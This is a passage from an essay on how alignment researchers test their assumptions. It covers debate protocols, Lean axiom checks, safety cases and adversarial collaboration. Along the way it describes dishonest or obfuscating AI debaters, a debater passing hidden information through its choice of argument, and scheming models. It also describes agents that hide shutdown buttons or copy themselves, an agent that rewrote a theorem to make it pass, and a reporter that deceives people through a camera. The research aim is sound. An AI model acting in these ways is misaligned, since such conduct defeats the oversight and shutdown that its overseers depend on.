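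Lakatos would call this exception-barring, which means narrowing a theorem to exclude its counterexamples. The theorem now covers only arguments that an AI system can write out in full, just as Euler's formula can be restricted to convex solids, where it holds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues called this requirement a limitation and asked whether some intermediate model could avoid it. It is a serious limit because an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version that people can check is, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* puts it, "completely infeasible for the AI to produce".

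### The stability assumption

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Alice still divides her claim into sub-claims, but Bob no longer has to find the false one. He assigns each sub-claim a probability of being true, and Alice must pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim until a person judges the last one.

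Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little. An obfuscated argument no longer helps her unless she knows where its flaw is.

The 2025 theorem has two parts. First, on average over many questions, Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's reward low by using more computation than she does. The computation he needs includes a factor that quadruples with each extra sub-claim and reaches about a million for ten. Second, an honest Alice can win no matter what Bob does, but only if she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is *stable*. Stable roughly means that if every sub-claim's probability shifts by less than ε, the conclusion's probability shifts by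 less than ε/2.

Suppose a conclusion rests on nine true sub-claims, and Bob lowers the probability of each from 100 to 90 percent. If the conclusion needs only a majority of them, its probability falls by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the argument is stable. If it needs all nine, its probability falls to 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. A mathematical proof is of the second kind because one false step invalidates it.

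Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that when a question depends on uncertain human judgement, an argument that a tiny change can overturn is unreliable anyway. They compare stability to a check used in meta-analysis, where researchers drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion holds. They point out that only honest debaters need stability. Without stability, an honest Alice may lose with a correct but delicate argument, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing. For mathematical sub-claims, they suggest requiring proofs in Lean instead.

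Developers can partly test the assumption that the AI systems can find stable arguments they are able to answer for. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, if the systems cannot, Alice's average reward in training falls below a known threshold. Debaters can make an unstable argument stable by taking a vote across many pieces of evidence, but only if the pieces are independent. Safety then depends on the assumption of independence, which is harder to test and which the protocol does not check.

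This step is the closest to lemma-incorporation. Stability replaces the failed lemma and gives a precise definition of the "robust enough" arguments that Barnes and Christiano had already identified when they analysed the failure. People can judge whether an argument is stable without knowing whether honesty wins, so the assumption does not beg the question in Rushby's sense. However, the first preprint's main theorem contained an error, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues redefined stability when correcting that error. A condition that is changed to save a proof needs support from outside that proof, and stability received some in 2026.

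### New results in 2026

In October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) made stability part of the rules. It measures stability by *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from another area of complexity theory. In the paper's example, Alice supports a claim by saying that most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and agree with it. Suppose she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are false, and Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding one by picking at random. If she says that only 50 papers agree, a single false one could decide the matter, and his chance of finding it may be only 1 in 50.

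Bob can compute this sensitivity from Alice's answers without knowing which are true. If it exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that give him at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one, and the debate continues there. Over three levels with ρ = 4, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so 300 repeated debates catch it about 99 percent of the time. With ρ = 50, the guaranteed chance per debate would be only 1 in 125,000.

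In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. The 2025 guarantee held only on average, and Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's. Li and colleagues also proved that, for a given way of dividing up a claim, with sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any method that can only ask people for their judgements, without access to how they reach them, needs at least on the order of ρᵈ questions. This proves, within this model, that large and delicate arguments are hard to check, as Barnes and Christiano had observed in trials.

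A rule that makes Alice lose for offering a sensitive argument excludes the troublesome cases, which is a little like monster-barring. It differs because the lower bound shows how much checking the excluded arguments would have required, and that a cleverer protocol could not avoid that much checking without learning more about how people judge.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), a group at MIT, reached a similar condition in *How to Avoid Debate*. They objected that the two AI systems in a debate may not be equally capable and may both be untruthful, so they designed protocols in which a single untrusted AI system convinces a judge. These protocols work if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, or if the source of the answers has a special algebraic structure. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can work for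 every computation, because the judge would have to check every answer when a few wrong ones could change the result. They knew the earlier work on debate, so their discovery is not fully independent, but they used different methods and still needed a form of robustness.

Other work does not solve the obfuscation problem. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to all-powerful debaters and shows that a judge can decide a debate about a calculation with a million logic gates by reading about 23 bits of it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can use its choice among winning arguments to convey information unrelated to the question.

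### Whether the debate programme is progressive

The theoretical side of the programme is progressive by Lakatos's later test. The condition researchers adopted after the 2020 failure led to a stronger guarantee and a lower bound, and connected the work to an existing part of complexity theory. The researchers also made most of their new assumptions explicit and said which ones they could not check.

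The meaning of "honest" has changed less than the meaning of "corrigible" did, but it has had a gap from the start, because human judgement is the standard of truth for the simplest questions in all these theorems. If the judges share a false belief, a debater that repeats it counts as honest. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe whatever they want to hear, and both the 2023 and the 2025 papers list human error as an open problem. Better protocols for dividing up arguments can't fix the judges' errors.

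Evidence from actual debates has also grown more slowly than the theory. Li and colleagues cite several experiments with language models that provide some evidence that debate helps certain limited AI judges. But the result that most redirected the programme came from people arguing about physics, and no theorem had predicted how often they would manage to obfuscate.

More trials would show whether stability is a real safeguard or just a way to excuse failures. If a dishonest debater won, defenders of the theory might say afterwards that the argument must have been unstable. The October protocol prevents this because Bob computes the sensitivity before anyone knows who is right. But he can do this only if both sides have agreed how the sub-claims combine, for example by majority vote. In ordinary arguments about law or medicine, people often disagree about that.

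## Writing down and testing assumptions

The debate researchers could turn stability into a rule because they had first written it down as an assumption. In 2026 a critic on the forum LessWrong complained that researchers in *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of idealized agents, sometimes skip this step. The critic, who had studied French philosophy before alignment, thought some writers in both fields leave their assumptions implicit and work backwards from abstractions.

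Andrew Critch's work on boundaries starts from everyday cases, such as an employee who keeps work out of private life. It later formalizes a boundary as an approximate *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings. Someone who knows the values of these variables learns almost nothing more about the system by observing its surroundings. One critic liked the idea but thought the mathematics gave it unjustified precision, and wanted theorists to base their theories on explicit axioms that readers could judge.

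Several readers disagreed with the critic. One argued that theory is unavoidable because nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and that the critic had confused asking theorists to work more carefully with asking them to work on something else. The critic accepted most of this and said the post was not an attack on agent foundations as such. Another reader listed researchers in the field who question the ideas they borrow, and added that analytic philosophers, whom the critic considered more rigorous, also argue from thought experiments without axioms. A reader who had lectured on agent foundations was more sympathetic to the critic. This reader argued that the field's theories should apply to any agent, so researchers ought to be asking whether ChatGPT, for example, uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. The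 few studies this reader knew of mostly just asked the models questions.

Soares and colleagues, Holtman and Nayebi stated many of the assumptions behind their shutdown theorems, so the complaint about unstated assumptions doesn't fit their work very well. Much of their trouble came from definitions. For example, listing the axioms would not have revealed that Nayebi's first switch-access term was always zero.

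### Axiom reports in Lean

The Lean command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom used in the theorem's proof or in anything the proof relies on. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, three axioms are standard and harmless. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third concerns grouping related objects together.

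Any other name in the list needs an explanation. sorryAx means the proof has a gap, perhaps in a lemma several files away. A name containing "_native" means the proof relies on the result of a compiled program. Anything else is an axiom that an author added, and the proof relies on that axiom being true.

Lean's axiom report omits conditions in the theorem's own statement. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), Yakov Pechersky proved that 3 = 4 assuming that 1 = 2, and Lean reported no axioms. That output is correct, because the lemma claims only that *if* 1 = 2, then 3 = 4.

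Suppose someone proving a safety theorem needs to assume that operators always notice danger. If they declare this as an axiom, it appears in the axiom report. If they make it a condition of the theorem, the report leaves it out, but anyone who reads the theorem's statement will see it. If they build it into the definition of "operator", readers have to look up that definition to find it. Vacuity checks won't flag the assumption, because it is possible, even though it may be false.

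Lean also has a stricter check, called comparator, for proofs from untrusted sources, and its manual gives "unaligned AI" as one reason to use it. A trusted person first writes the statement in a separate file. Comparator then confirms that the submitted theorem and every definition it uses match that file, that several independently written kernels accept the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. This would catch an AI agent that rewrites a theorem to make it easier, as the Kimi agent did in the CLEVER audit, but not a mistake in the trusted file.

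### The seL4 list

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Its developers have proved that its C code meets a specification, and on some processors they have extended the proof to the compiled program. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they explain in ordinary language what they take on trust. They assume, for instance, that about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code for ARM processors are correct, that the hardware works as their model predicts, and that about 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel in the right state.

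Some entries are conditions that users must meet. Certain devices write directly to memory and could overwrite the kernel, so the proof applies only if users verify the driver of any such device they attach. Another entry is an assumption the developers know is false. Their proof of confidentiality assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak, but the model leaves out timing, which an attacker may be able to measure. They therefore claim only that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model.

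The list has also guided further work. In 2009 the developers assumed that the compiler was correct, but they later built a tool that checks its output and dropped the assumption for processors the tool supports. They advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead, which they consider much more likely to cause problems. This is their own judgement, but it agrees with Fonseca and colleagues' finding that most bugs in three verified systems were at the interfaces.

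The seL4 team's list of assumptions doesn't cover whether the proved security properties are the ones a particular user needs. The proof doesn't assume that they are, so even a complete list would omit it. The team had an advantage over alignment theorists, since most of their entries concern a particular piece of code or hardware that an engineer can inspect.

### Assurance cases

When no proof covers the whole system, engineers can still write out the argument that it is safe. An *assurance case*, or *safety case* if the claim is about safety, breaks a main claim into smaller ones and connects each to evidence. In some methods, reviewers also record *defeaters*, specific doubts that could overturn a claim, which the case's writers must answer or leave visibly open. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear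 industry in 1965. The UK's AI Security Institute published a version for AI systems with hacking abilities. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a structured way to argue that a risk is acceptable.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, meaning that an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

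1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind's researchers supported the second premise with tests. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) looked for reasons to doubt the argument and found the first premise poorly supported. The requirement for stealth depended on a claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and DeepMind supported this claim only with a short paragraph of analogy.

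Barrett and colleagues offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both were accidents, so neither involved concealment. But a saboteur might be able to disguise a harmful update as a mistake without exceptional stealth, so the premise needs better evidence than an analogy.

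The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "the AI model" included its memory and tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant one research group or the whole of Google. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system. A boundary that is too narrow leaves some risks unaddressed, and one that is too wide makes the designers responsible for things they can't control. He argues that for advanced AI, steps like this run into unsolved questions that agent foundations studies. If he is right, developers who switch from theorems to safety cases will still have to settle the concepts.

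A safety case is also conclusion-first, because its authors set out to show that a system is safe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, worries that this puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe." Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers should build the case throughout development, so that it records how they found and reduced each danger. They think AI developers often write one at release, when the main argument left is that tests found nothing wrong. They also object that the 2024 template connects a claim of no risk of novel cyberattacks to evidence without an argument in between. To write that argument, an author would have to state assumptions, such as that the tests brought out everything the system can do.

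In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and described full safety cases as something to work towards. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the guidelines require someone from another team to write a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument, and that the training team has to respond. How well this works depends on whether the claims are specific enough to challenge. That same month, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that can be cleanly verified or falsified.

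### Finding out how much a theorem needs

Once researchers have written an assumption down, they can try to prove the theorem with a weaker one. Turner and Tadepalli did this when they replaced optimality with retargetability. *Reverse mathematics*, which the logician Harvey Friedman began in the 1970s, is a systematic version of this. It starts from a known theorem and a set of axioms too weak to prove it. The logician adds an axiom strong enough to prove the theorem, then tries to derive that axiom from the theorem. If this derivation, called the *reversal*, succeeds, no weaker axiom would have been enough.

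An increasing sequence of numbers that never passes some bound has a limit. Suppose we number all computer programs from 1 upwards, run them side by side, and add 1/2ᵐ to a running total whenever program m halts. The total only increases and never exceeds 1, so it has a limit by this theorem. Anyone who knew that limit exactly could find out whether program m ever halts by waiting until the total is less than 1/2ᵐ below the limit. If program m hasn't halted by then, it never will, because halting would push the total past the limit.

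The theorem therefore implies that the set of all halting programs exists. The weak axioms can't prove this, because they guarantee the existence only of sets that a computer could calculate, and no computer can decide which programs halt. The same argument works for many other sets, and logicians use it to show that the theorem about limits is equivalent to an axiom called arithmetical comprehension.

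Reverse mathematics is a disciplined form of conclusion-first work. The theorem comes first, but its terms and the weak starting axioms stay fixed. A successful reversal derives the added axiom from the theorem, which shows that the axiom was no stronger than necessary. This is exactly what Rushby's strict test for question-begging detects, but it is no fault here because nobody uses the axiom to persuade sceptics that the theorem is true. In alignment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a result with a similar form: a robot that is certain of an action's value waits for a human's decision only if the human is rational. But alignment researchers have no agreed set of weak axioms to start from, and a reversal can't show whether a real system satisfies the assumption it identifies.

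Modellers test numerical assumptions with *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the inputs to see how much the result changes. In the earlier illustration of the off-switch game, an action is worth either +10 or −20 to a person. The table varies the person's error rate and the robot's confidence that the action is worth +10.

| Robot's confidence | Human error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting | Robot's choice |
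|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7.9 | 7.0 | Wait |
| 90% | 15% | 7.35 | 7.0 | Wait |
| 93% | 10% | 8.23 | 7.9 | Wait |
| 93% | 15% | 7.70 | 7.9 | Act |

The robot waits throughout this range when only one number varies, but it stops waiting when both rise together, so modellers also vary the inputs jointly. Even then, they test only the numbers in the model. Carey's robot bypassed the human because of a sign error in its reward function, and testing any range of error rates would have missed that.

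### Testing a definition before using it

None of these methods shows whether a definition captures the intended concept. Wentworth, who told the story about the telephone engineers, recommends working out a definition for one use case at a time, because the important constraints are easier to see in context. The researcher then tries to apply those constraints to other use cases, and only afterwards looks for a unifying definition. Wentworth doesn't expect a good result from fewer than three cases, and compares the process to triangulating a point on a map. He advises choosing cases that feel as different from one another as possible while still seeming to involve the same concept.

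For "allows shutdown", the three cases might be an agent with an off switch, an agent that writes software for other machines, and an agent that advises the person who controls the switch. Utility indifference works fairly well in the first case but fails in the second, as the construction machinery example showed. A researcher who studied only the off switch would have no reason to notice this failure.

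A researcher can also ask whether the arguments for a definition would support a different one equally well. "The agent does not resist shutdown" could mean that it halts when the shutdown button is pressed, or that it never acts to make a press less likely. An agent that hides the button from its operators but halts whenever they press it meets the first definition but not the second. If the informal arguments support both equally well, the researcher does not yet have a reason to choose one over the other.

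The third test is to list cases the definition must exclude before proving anything. For shutdown, these could include an agent that halts after starting a copy of itself, one that talks its operators out of pressing the button, and one whose wire has been cut. The last case would have exposed the flaw in Nayebi's first definition, which counted an agent with a cut wire as shut down. Only wrong answers reveal that a specification is too weak, because a weak specification can accept every right answer, as Dai and colleagues' example of the last drop in a list showed.

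The evidence for these tests is mostly hindsight. They would have caught several of the errors described in earlier sections, but Wentworth's number three comes from his own experience. The tests also depend on people agreeing about the cases, and Holtman and Turner could not agree about a button pressed by a falling rock.

### A register for one theorem

Researchers can combine these checks in a register that connects each assumption to the step that uses it. Here is an invented one, for the theorem "an agent of type T allows shutdown". An agent of type T uses utility indifference. It first decides whether to tamper with its shutdown button, then either works or halts. The proof has four steps:

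1. The agent takes the first action with the highest expected score.
2. Because it receives compensation after a press, its expected score for each action equals what it would expect if nobody pressed the button.
3. By that measure, leaving the button alone scores higher than tampering, so the agent leaves it alone.
4. After a press, halting scores highest, so the agent halts.

| Assumption | Step that uses it | How to check it | What fails without it |
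|---|---|---|---|
| The agent picks whatever it expects to score highest | 1 and 4 | Give the trained agent choices with a known best answer | A habit learned in training could lead it to tamper |
| The compensation is exact | 2 | Recalculate it in simulation for different chances of a press | The agent gains by causing or preventing presses |
| Tampering lowers the score the agent expects if nobody presses | 3 | Offer it ways to make presses coincide with bad news | It may tamper even when this takes effort |
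| Halting scores highest after a press | 4 | Press the button in simulation | The agent keeps working |
| The agent detects a press exactly when one happens | 2 and 4 | Cut the wire, and send false signals | It may miss a real press |
| "Allows shutdown" means only that this agent halts | None; it concerns the reading | Try the definition on an agent that has already started a copy | The theorem holds, but the copy keeps running |

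The second column matters most for the third assumption. An author might first write "tampering takes effort", which looks obvious and is easy to confirm but isn't enough for step 3. That step compares what the agent expects *if nobody presses the button*, and effort is only part of that. The button-pressing arm in Soares and colleagues' coin example takes effort to build, yet it nearly doubles the score the agent expects without a press. An author who has to connect the assumption to the step is more likely to notice the problem.

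Nobody seems to have compared research groups that keep such registers with groups that don't. People can also only list the assumptions they notice. In 2018, Irving and colleagues stated several assumptions about debate, but they didn't state the assumption that a debater can locate the mistake in a wrong argument. Barnes and Christiano identified it only after trials with people.

A longer register may catch more, but people are less likely to read it. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers have complained since at least 2008 of "shelf-ware", safety cases that sit unused after approval. One remedy is to order the entries by importance. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a way for developers to decide which defeaters to investigate first. It also reports that confidence is hard to estimate numerically, although trying can improve the case. In the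 sample register, the fifth assumption deserves early attention because two steps depend on it and because, as Turner pointed out to Holtman, nobody knows how to make an advanced agent reliably identify a button press.

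## Adversarial collaboration and outside review

People who want a theorem to be true have trouble noticing assumptions missing from their register. Critics will look in different places, but they also have conclusions they want to reach, and arguing in public gives both sides reasons to hold their positions. Turner and Holtman needed a long exchange of comments before they agreed on what one abstract meant. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what result would count against each of them.

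### The procedure

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a protocol for such studies and called the method new. Four months later, in an *Erratum*, they apologised to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had settled a dispute about goal-setting in a similar way in 1988. The main steps of the 2001 protocol are:

1. A researcher who is tempted to write a critique proposes joint research instead. If the disagreement is deep, the rivals ask a trusted colleague to act as *arbiter*.
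2. The rivals agree on a first study. Each names results that would change their mind at least partly, and says how they would interpret results they don't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
3. Everyone accepts that the first study will be inconclusive. After seeing the results, each side may propose one more experiment.
4. The arbiter controls the data and settles disagreements along the way.
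5. All of them sign one article. If they still disagree, each side adds its own discussion, at a length fixed in advance. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other.

The written record in step 2 makes it harder for anyone to decide afterwards that an unwelcome result was never relevant.

### Bank tellers and feminists

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. Most thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller at all. This breaks a rule of probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

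The 2001 dispute was about people's estimates of *how many* women like Linda fit each description. Kahneman and Tversky had found the same error when different groups of people estimated each number. Ralph Hertwig thought the word "and" caused this result. "We invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, and if participants read "bank tellers and feminists" that way, a higher number is not a mistake. He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he expected to remove the error. Kahneman expected the error to remain. Barbara Mellers was the arbiter and collected the data.

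The table gives the average estimates of how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to each category. The three experiments differed in how many unrelated categories, such as high school teachers, each participant also had to estimate.

| Description | One other category | No other category | Five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| With "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
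| With "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment favoured Kahneman but contradicted a prediction the two men shared, that "bank tellers who are feminists" would produce no error. Hertwig suspected that the extra category had interfered, so he proposed the second experiment, in which the error disappeared with the wording "and are" but remained with "and". Kahneman called this a complete surprise. He proposed the third experiment, with more categories, and the error returned.

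Neither man accepted the other's theory. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that the experiments had found conditions under which his explanation did not apply. They also discovered that unrelated categories change the answers, which nobody had predicted. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports a replication that found the error again for Linda but not for James, the study's other character. The entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* in FORRT's catalogue of replications records no support for the ambiguity explanation.

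### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium used the method on a much larger scale to test two theories of consciousness. According to neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's *global neuronal workspace theory*, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across many regions, including the prefrontal cortex at the front. Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* starts from axioms about experience and derives a mathematical measure of how far a system's parts form a whole. Its proponents expect the areas that matter for consciousness to be at the back of the brain.

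In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people clearly visible images for varying lengths of time while recording their brain activity. Before the experiment, the theories' proponents and a neutral team had registered the design, the conflicting predictions and how they would interpret each outcome.

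| | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity shows what a person sees | The prefrontal cortex takes part | The back of the brain is enough | Some information at the front, but certain features of the images barely appeared there |
| Timing | A burst at the front when an image appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the image lasts | Lasting activity at the back, and generally no burst when the image disappeared |
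| Synchronised areas | Front and back, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Some between front and back, but none that lasted at the back |

Both theories failed at least one test. The institute that led the study reported that the results challenge core assumptions of both (*Rethinking Consciousness*, idw, 2025).

Even so, the proponents of integrated information theory wrote in the paper's supplement that the results corroborate their overall claim. They counted two of their three predictions as supported and acknowledged that the one about synchronisation was not. Christof Koch, who favours the theory, conceded a 25-year-old bet with the philosopher David Chalmers, as Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* recounts. But he did not give up the theory by conceding, because the bet was about whether scientists would find a clear signature of consciousness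 in the brain by 2023.

After the first results came out in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of their objections was that the predictions tested did not follow from the theory's core ideas. If that is right, the experiment provides little evidence for or against the theory's axioms or its mathematical measure. The protocol specified what each side predicted, but not how closely each prediction followed from its theory.

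A contest between two theories also leaves other theories untested. A 2022 review listed 22 biological theories of consciousness, according to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*. Still, Dehaene, Tononi, Koch and Chalmers all signed a paper that reports failures on both sides, which they probably would not have written separately.

### Forecasts of AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on the question of how dangerous AI is, which no experiment could answer in time. It brought together 22 people who disagreed. The concerned group were experts in the subject, and the sceptical group were mostly *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. They read and discussed each other's arguments, and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers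 would change their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports little convergence. At the end, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the gap was whether evaluators would conclude before 2030 that AI systems can acquire resources and avoid being switched off. By their own estimates, learning the answer would close the gap by only about 1 percentage point out of 20.

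The groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI will cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent. Much of their dispute was therefore about speed and how to reason. The sceptics gave more weight to how slowly societies have usually changed, and expected strong evidence before accepting an extraordinary claim. The journalist Dylan Matthews pointed out that if the groups had disagreed because they lacked information or had not heard the other side, weeks of exposure to both should have changed their views more.

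The study had only 22 participants, so it can't show how such groups behave in general. But comparing it with the Linda experiments suggests that adversarial collaboration works best when the rivals can get an answer soon. Kahneman and Hertwig had new data after each round, while the forecasters had only each other's arguments.

### When the dispute is about a definition

Some of the questions in a dispute over a safety theorem can be settled. We can calculate whether a given agent satisfies a formal definition. This gives formal work an advantage over the Cogitate study, where people could argue about whether a prediction followed from the theory at all. Experiments can also test how readers understand an abstract, much as they could test how Mellers's participants understood "and". But no experiment can decide whether "corrigible" *should* cover an agent that halts when a rock falls on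 its shutdown button.

Nobody seems to have published a protocol for adversarial collaboration over a definition in alignment, so what follows is only a proposal. Suppose one researcher wants to prove that a design "allows shutdown" and another doubts it. Before the proof begins, they could put five things in writing:

- *Cases the definition must classify.* Each rival lists agents and says whether they allow shutdown, including an agent that halts after starting a copy of itself. If they can't agree about a case, the disagreement is about the concept, and they use two different words.
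- *Held-back cases.* The critic gives the arbiter further cases that the author sees only after fixing the definition. Otherwise the author can fit the definition to the list, as one might fit a curve to known data.
- *A counterexample that would sink the theorem.* They might agree that the claim fails if an agent meets the definition and still gives up some of its reward to prevent a press. The author may then try a new definition, but the critic may add new cases.
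- *An assumption whose failure would void the result.* For utility indifference this could be the exactness of the compensation. The rivals also say what evidence would show that the assumption fails in a real system.
- *The sentence for the abstract.* They agree on the strongest claim the theorem would support. The arbiter could then give the abstract to researchers who haven't read the paper, ask them what it implies about deployed systems, and change the wording if many of them overstate it.

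Such a list would have caught the cut wire in Nayebi's first definition but missed other errors. The deal that defeated one repair of utility indifference surprised the people working on the problem, so a critic might not have thought to list it.

The procedure also needs two rivals who want to work together. Mellers and colleagues admitted that collaborating with an adversary is not easy, and alignment theorists have less to gain from it than psychologists do, because the failure of a definition is seldom surprising enough to publish. If the rivals share a blind spot, they will leave the same cases off their list, so at least one of them should come from outside the research programme.

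### Builder and breaker

Some alignment researchers already use a method that resembles part of adversarial collaboration. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described its search for a way to make an AI system report what it knows. It wrote the description as a dialogue between a *builder*, who proposes methods, and a *breaker*, who tries to describe how each could fail.

In the main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people can see the diamond only through a camera. The builder proposes to train a "reporter" to answer questions about the diamond, using examples where people know the right answers. The breaker replies that the reporter might learn to answer as a person watching the camera would. It would then be right in every training example, but if a thief took the diamond and put a photograph in front of the camera, it would report that the diamond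 was safe. The builder has to change the proposal, and the exchange continues.

The breaker must tell a coherent story but doesn't have to show that it is likely. This is a demanding standard for a builder who already has a favourite proposal. Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, thinks the exchange works better as a cooperative game than as a contest, because both players want the same thing. He applies it to *deconfusion*, which LessWrong's *Deconfusion* describes as learning to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He notes that the exchange is, to an extent, the ordinary method of philosophy.

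Another researcher objected that people take the breaker's stories too far, hearing how basic reinforcement learning *could* go wrong and concluding that it won't work, without asking under what conditions the problem would arise. This is a fair complaint when the target is a training method, because one imagined failure is weak evidence of how often failures happen. It has less force when the target is a theorem about all agents of a certain kind, because a single such agent without the claimed property refutes the theorem.

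The method has no arbiter, and the players don't agree beforehand on what would end the game. In the Alignment Research Center's dialogue, the same people also wrote both parts. That is useful practice in self-criticism, but when they play the breaker, they can only raise objections they think of themselves.

### The 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers

Outside review brings in people who did not choose the research question. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was considering funding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the paper "Corrigibility" and much of the work in agent foundations. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it set up a review of five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous two years.

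In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) responded to the reviews of three of the papers. Four of the grant-maker's technical advisers and eight outsiders wrote the reviews. According to MIRI (2016), the outsiders were seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the advisers judged that agent foundations had limited potential to reduce risk compared with other research. They also agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Despite "strong reservations", Open Philanthropy still recommended $500,000 for MIRI, partly because MIRI had been early to describe the problem of aligning AI with human values and might improve.

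Soares called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts responded. He attached some thoughts on MIRI's methods that Yudkowsky had written before the reviews, so readers could compare the two. This resembles the arbiter's record in Mellers and colleagues' protocol, although Yudkowsky described methods rather than listing criticisms that would change his mind.

The two organisations had not agreed on what the reviews were for. MIRI had assumed that the internal reviewers would need to talk to its researchers to see why the papers mattered, and was surprised when the decision relied heavily on their reviews. Open Philanthropy was surprised by this reaction. One of MIRI's researchers also explained that two of the papers had been chosen less for their difficulty than for showing two simple approaches to uncertainty about mathematics that proved hard to combine. He said that separating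 these approaches helped lead to logical induction.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more than seven times as much as in 2016, citing an anonymous expert who was impressed by the paper on logical induction. A critic complained that the explanation for the grant was very short and that no journal had published the paper. The 2016 reviewers and the 2017 expert read different work, so they didn't necessarily disagree, but the contrast shows how much a review of a theoretical programme can depend on which papers the reviewers see.

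The leading AI systems of 2026 all use deep learning, so the advisers were right about the direction AI would take. It is less clear whether they were right about agent foundations because, if Long is correct, safety cases may depend on its open questions too.

### AI systems as critics

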